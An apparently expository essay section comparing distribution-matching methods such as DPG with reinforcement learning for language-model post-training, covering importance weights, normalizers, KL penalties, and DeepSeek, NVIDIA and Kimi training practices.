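Rejection-sampling fine-tuning follows the forward-KL gradient, so it is also a form of distribution matching. Sessa and colleagues make this point about earlier work that trained models on best-of-N samples, including that of Meta's Llama team in 2023. For V3.2, DeepSeek similarly used specialist models to generate training data for the final model. Models trained on that data performed only slightly below the specialists, and further RL removed the gap.

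Moonshot AI's Kimi models use an update derived from a tilted target. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) gives the loss for one round of training as

E[ ( (1/η)·ln(π(x)/π_t(x)) − r(x) + b )² ],

where π_t is the policy at the start of the round, the average is over its samples, η sets the strength of the tilt and b is a baseline for the prompt. With the right baseline, the loss is zero when π(x) is proportional to π_t(x)·exp(η·r(x)). FlowRL's squared loss has the same form, but its reference is a fixed base model.

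At the first step of a round, π and π_t are identical, so the logarithm is zero and the gradient matches that of ordinary RL with a baseline. The target changes with each round. If every round reached its optimum, T rounds would give a policy proportional to a(x)·exp(T·η·r(x)), as if β were 1/(T·η). At η = 1, a hundred rounds would correspond to β = 0.01, and the effective β would approach zero as training continued.

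On-policy distillation is a more direct form of matching. For V4, DeepSeek entirely replaced the final mixed RL stage of V3.2 with this method, combining more than ten specialists into one model by minimizing

Σ w_i·KL(π‖E_i),

where E_i is the i-th specialist and w_i its weight. The specialists are fixed targets and the loss contains no reward, but RL still shapes the result because GRPO trained them. Accurate matching can't restore a correct solution that a specialist lost under GRPO.

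Developers therefore do use distribution matching when they can easily sample from the target or read its probabilities token by token. They leave out DPG's combination of a fixed, reward-based target and importance weights. They don't explain why, so most of the possible reasons have to be inferred.

### Rare successes and large weights

Suppose the base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts. In batches of 512 attempts, about 95% of batches would contain no successes, and it would take about 20 batches on average to find one.

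This drawback alone doesn't favor RL, because GRPO also learns nothing from a group of answers that all fail. The methods differ in how heavily they weight a rare success. In a GRPO group of 16 answers, a single success gets a normalized reward of about 3.9. Under DPG, its weight at the start of training is 1/Z, or 10,000. Weights this large made forward KL noisy in the f-DPG experiments.

Developers often remove such problems from the training data. DeepSeek kept a synthetic agent task for V3.2 only if at least one of 100 attempts succeeded. A task that the model solves once in 10,000 attempts would pass that test 1% of the time. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter research model on prompts that the model neither always solved nor always failed. After such filtering, most acceptance rates would be above roughly 1%, so DPG's initial weights would mostly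 be below about 100. Weights of that size are still large, but much easier to manage than weights of 10,000.

The compute needed for sampling is a documented reason in one case. Sessa and colleagues call sampling from the best-of-N distribution prohibitive for large N, which is one of their reasons for working in rounds of best-of-two.

DeepSeek also documented a problem with large weights, although it concerned the KL penalty rather than a reward-based target. GRPO's original penalty estimates the KL for each sampled token as

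a/π − ln(a/π) − 1,

where a and π are the token's probabilities under the reference model and the policy. This estimate is correct on average for samples from the current policy, but its gradient is not the one intended. It pushes the token's probability up with a weight of a/π − 1, or 99 for a token that the policy makes 100 times less likely than the reference model does. Apart from the baseline of 1, this is the DPG weight with the reference model as the target.

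DeepSeek found that these weights made updates noisy, degraded the model's samples and destabilized training. Its correction multiplies the estimate by the ratio of the token's probability under the current policy to its probability when sampled. For a fresh sample, the weight then becomes ln(a/π), or 4.6 for the same token. DeepSeek encountered weights like DPG's in a large training run and removed them. This is the most direct evidence from a production developer that noisy weights are a practical obstacle to DPG, though capping the weights might also have helped.

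### A normalizer for every prompt

DPG needs an estimate of Z for each prompt, which several popular methods avoid. *GVPO++* (2026) notes that DPO, for example, never computes Z explicitly. DPO writes the reward of a response as β·ln(π(x)/a(x)) + β·ln Z and compares two responses to the same prompt, so the Z terms cancel.

An error in the normalizer matters more in matching than in ordinary RL. In the Kimi loss, the correct baseline is (ln Z)/η. With any other baseline, the loss at the tilted policy equals the square of the baseline's error, and the policy that minimizes the loss differs slightly from the tilted policy. An ordinary policy gradient stays correct on average with any such baseline. But when η is small, the mean reward is a good substitute for the correct baseline. If a quarter of the answers earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the mean is 0.25, while the correct baseline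 is 0.260 at η = 0.1 and 0.357 at η = 1.

The compute and memory needed to estimate the normalizer Z are probably a minor reason that production training rarely uses distribution matching, and no developer cited here gives them as a reason. GRPO already samples a group of answers to each prompt, and α-DPG estimated Z from four answers per prompt on Lean without clear harm. The estimate also requires each answer's probability under the base model, so that model has to stay in memory, as it does in KL-penalized RL. Only recipes without a KL penalty avoid this requirement.

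### Mature RL software

RL had a head start because early efforts to reproduce ChatGPT built on PPO. Developers can now also use open-source RL libraries such as verl, which NVIDIA used for its 1.5-billion-parameter model. This head start may have kept developers from trying DPG, though this is an inference. It explains the early years better than the present, since DPG can reuse the RL training loop.

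DeepSeek's work on distillation also suggests that software isn't a serious barrier. Earlier implementations of on-policy distillation reused RL software by using ln(E_i/π) as the reward for each sampled token. DeepSeek considered the resulting gradient too noisy and instead computed the exact KL over the whole vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens. For this it built a system that loads teachers from storage on demand, caches their internal outputs and computes the divergence with custom code. A developer willing to build such a system could easily change a weight formula if it expected a substantial benefit.

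Distillation software already offers a choice of divergence. The SWIFT toolkit, for example, has a setting that selects forward KL, Jensen-Shannon or reverse KL, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026).

### One good answer per question

DPG's main advantage is the variety of its outputs, which matters little to someone who reads a single answer. On Lean, the α-DPG models with the best coverage were about ten points less accurate on a single attempt than the best plain RL models, and most developers of a general-purpose assistant would choose accuracy over coverage.

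Published results reflect this priority. Google DeepMind compares Gemma 4 with other models on Arena, where people judge one response from each model, and doesn't report coverage over many attempts in its benchmark tables. NVIDIA's headline results are gains in pass@1, including 14.7 points on mathematics and 13.9 on code. These results show an emphasis on single answers, but it is an inference that this emphasis influenced the choice of algorithm.

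In an online discussion of the Bayesian view of KL-penalized RL, one participant also questioned whether variety should come from the base model. The participant argued that the best action is usually not random, and that anyone who wants ten different answers should reward variety directly. To the participant, staying close to the distribution of web text seemed more like a shortcut. Korbak replied that web text might already reflect human knowledge and values that a reward model lacks. The reward model would then need to be reliable only on text similar to the base model's. This reply is strongest when the reward is a flawed model of human preferences and weaker when a program can check the answer.

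Developers value variety during training. NVIDIA reports that a policy's outputs can narrow too early, which stalls learning. To counter this, it used a high sampling temperature of 1.2, clipping limits that allow larger increases than decreases in a token's probability, and a small KL penalty. These methods all fit within ordinary RL, so developers can increase exploration without switching to DPG.

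### No fixed reference model

Without a KL penalty, there is no fixed target distribution to match. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the penalty has become less common since developers began training on answers that programs can check, and many reasoning codebases turn it off. The research recipe *DeepTool* (2026) includes the penalty in its formula but sets the coefficient to 0.0.

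NVIDIA argues for keeping a small penalty, with β = 0.0001. It says that removing the penalty suits models that haven't yet had supervised fine-tuning, whereas its own starting model could already write coherent reasoning. But as training progressed, the KL term could dominate the loss and shrink the updates, so NVIDIA periodically replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and reset the optimizer. One such reset restored performance on coding benchmarks after a sharp decline.

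After a reset, the penalty no longer protects correct solutions that the policy has already lost, whereas DPG's fixed target would keep them.

NVIDIA says it resets the reference model because a fixed one can penalize useful changes. The same objection applies to DPG. Suppose the base model answers a problem directly 99.9% of the time and is right in 10% of those attempts. In the other 0.1%, it reasons at length and is right 90% of the time. If the target keeps only the base model's correct answers, fewer than 1% of them use long reasoning.

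If the policy can choose a method but can't foresee which attempts will fail, minimizing the forward KL reproduces the target's share of long reasoning and gives a success rate of about 11%. Plain RL would favor long reasoning and could approach 90% if it sampled it often enough to discover its advantage. A fixed target built from the base model therefore works poorly when training is meant to make a rare but better method common. This is probably one of the stronger reasons for using RL on reasoning tasks, although the link from NVIDIA's observation to DPG is an inference.

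### Hilton's argument that many methods can work

DPG may also be rare because developers don't need it. In the same discussion of the Bayesian view, Jacob Hilton, who co-wrote the overoptimization study with Gao and colleagues, argued that any method can be made to work if it raises reward reasonably well and limits how much the policy changes. For example, well-tuned PPO might need no KL penalty, because its clipping already limits how fast the policy changes. Hilton restricted this claim to training that optimizes the policy only a little. With much more optimization, he expected the balance between exploring new outputs and exploiting known ones to become important.

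Korbak found this plausible but replied that early stopping and clipping act as implicit KL penalties, so one can still view training with them as updating a prior. He also repeated that better exploration can't prevent collapse when the optimal policy is itself collapsed.

The two positions are largely compatible, because Hilton's claim is about short training runs and Korbak's is about the optimum. The study by Gao and colleagues supports Hilton's claim, since they found that a KL penalty had about the same effect on true reward as stopping early. If many methods work about equally well, developers have little reason to give up one they already know how to tune.

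Reasoning training now involves far more optimization. DeepSeek trained V3.2 with thousands of RL steps, and NVIDIA used about 16,000 GPU-hours to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Clipping limits each update relative to a recent policy but doesn't limit total drift over thousands of updates, so it is a weak substitute for a prior. NVIDIA's trouble with entropy loss is the kind of exploration problem Hilton anticipated. A method that preserves variety might therefore be more useful now than it was in 2022. However, the largest DPG experiment described above used a 7-billion-parameter model and 200 training steps, which is too small to show whether the method would work in a production run.
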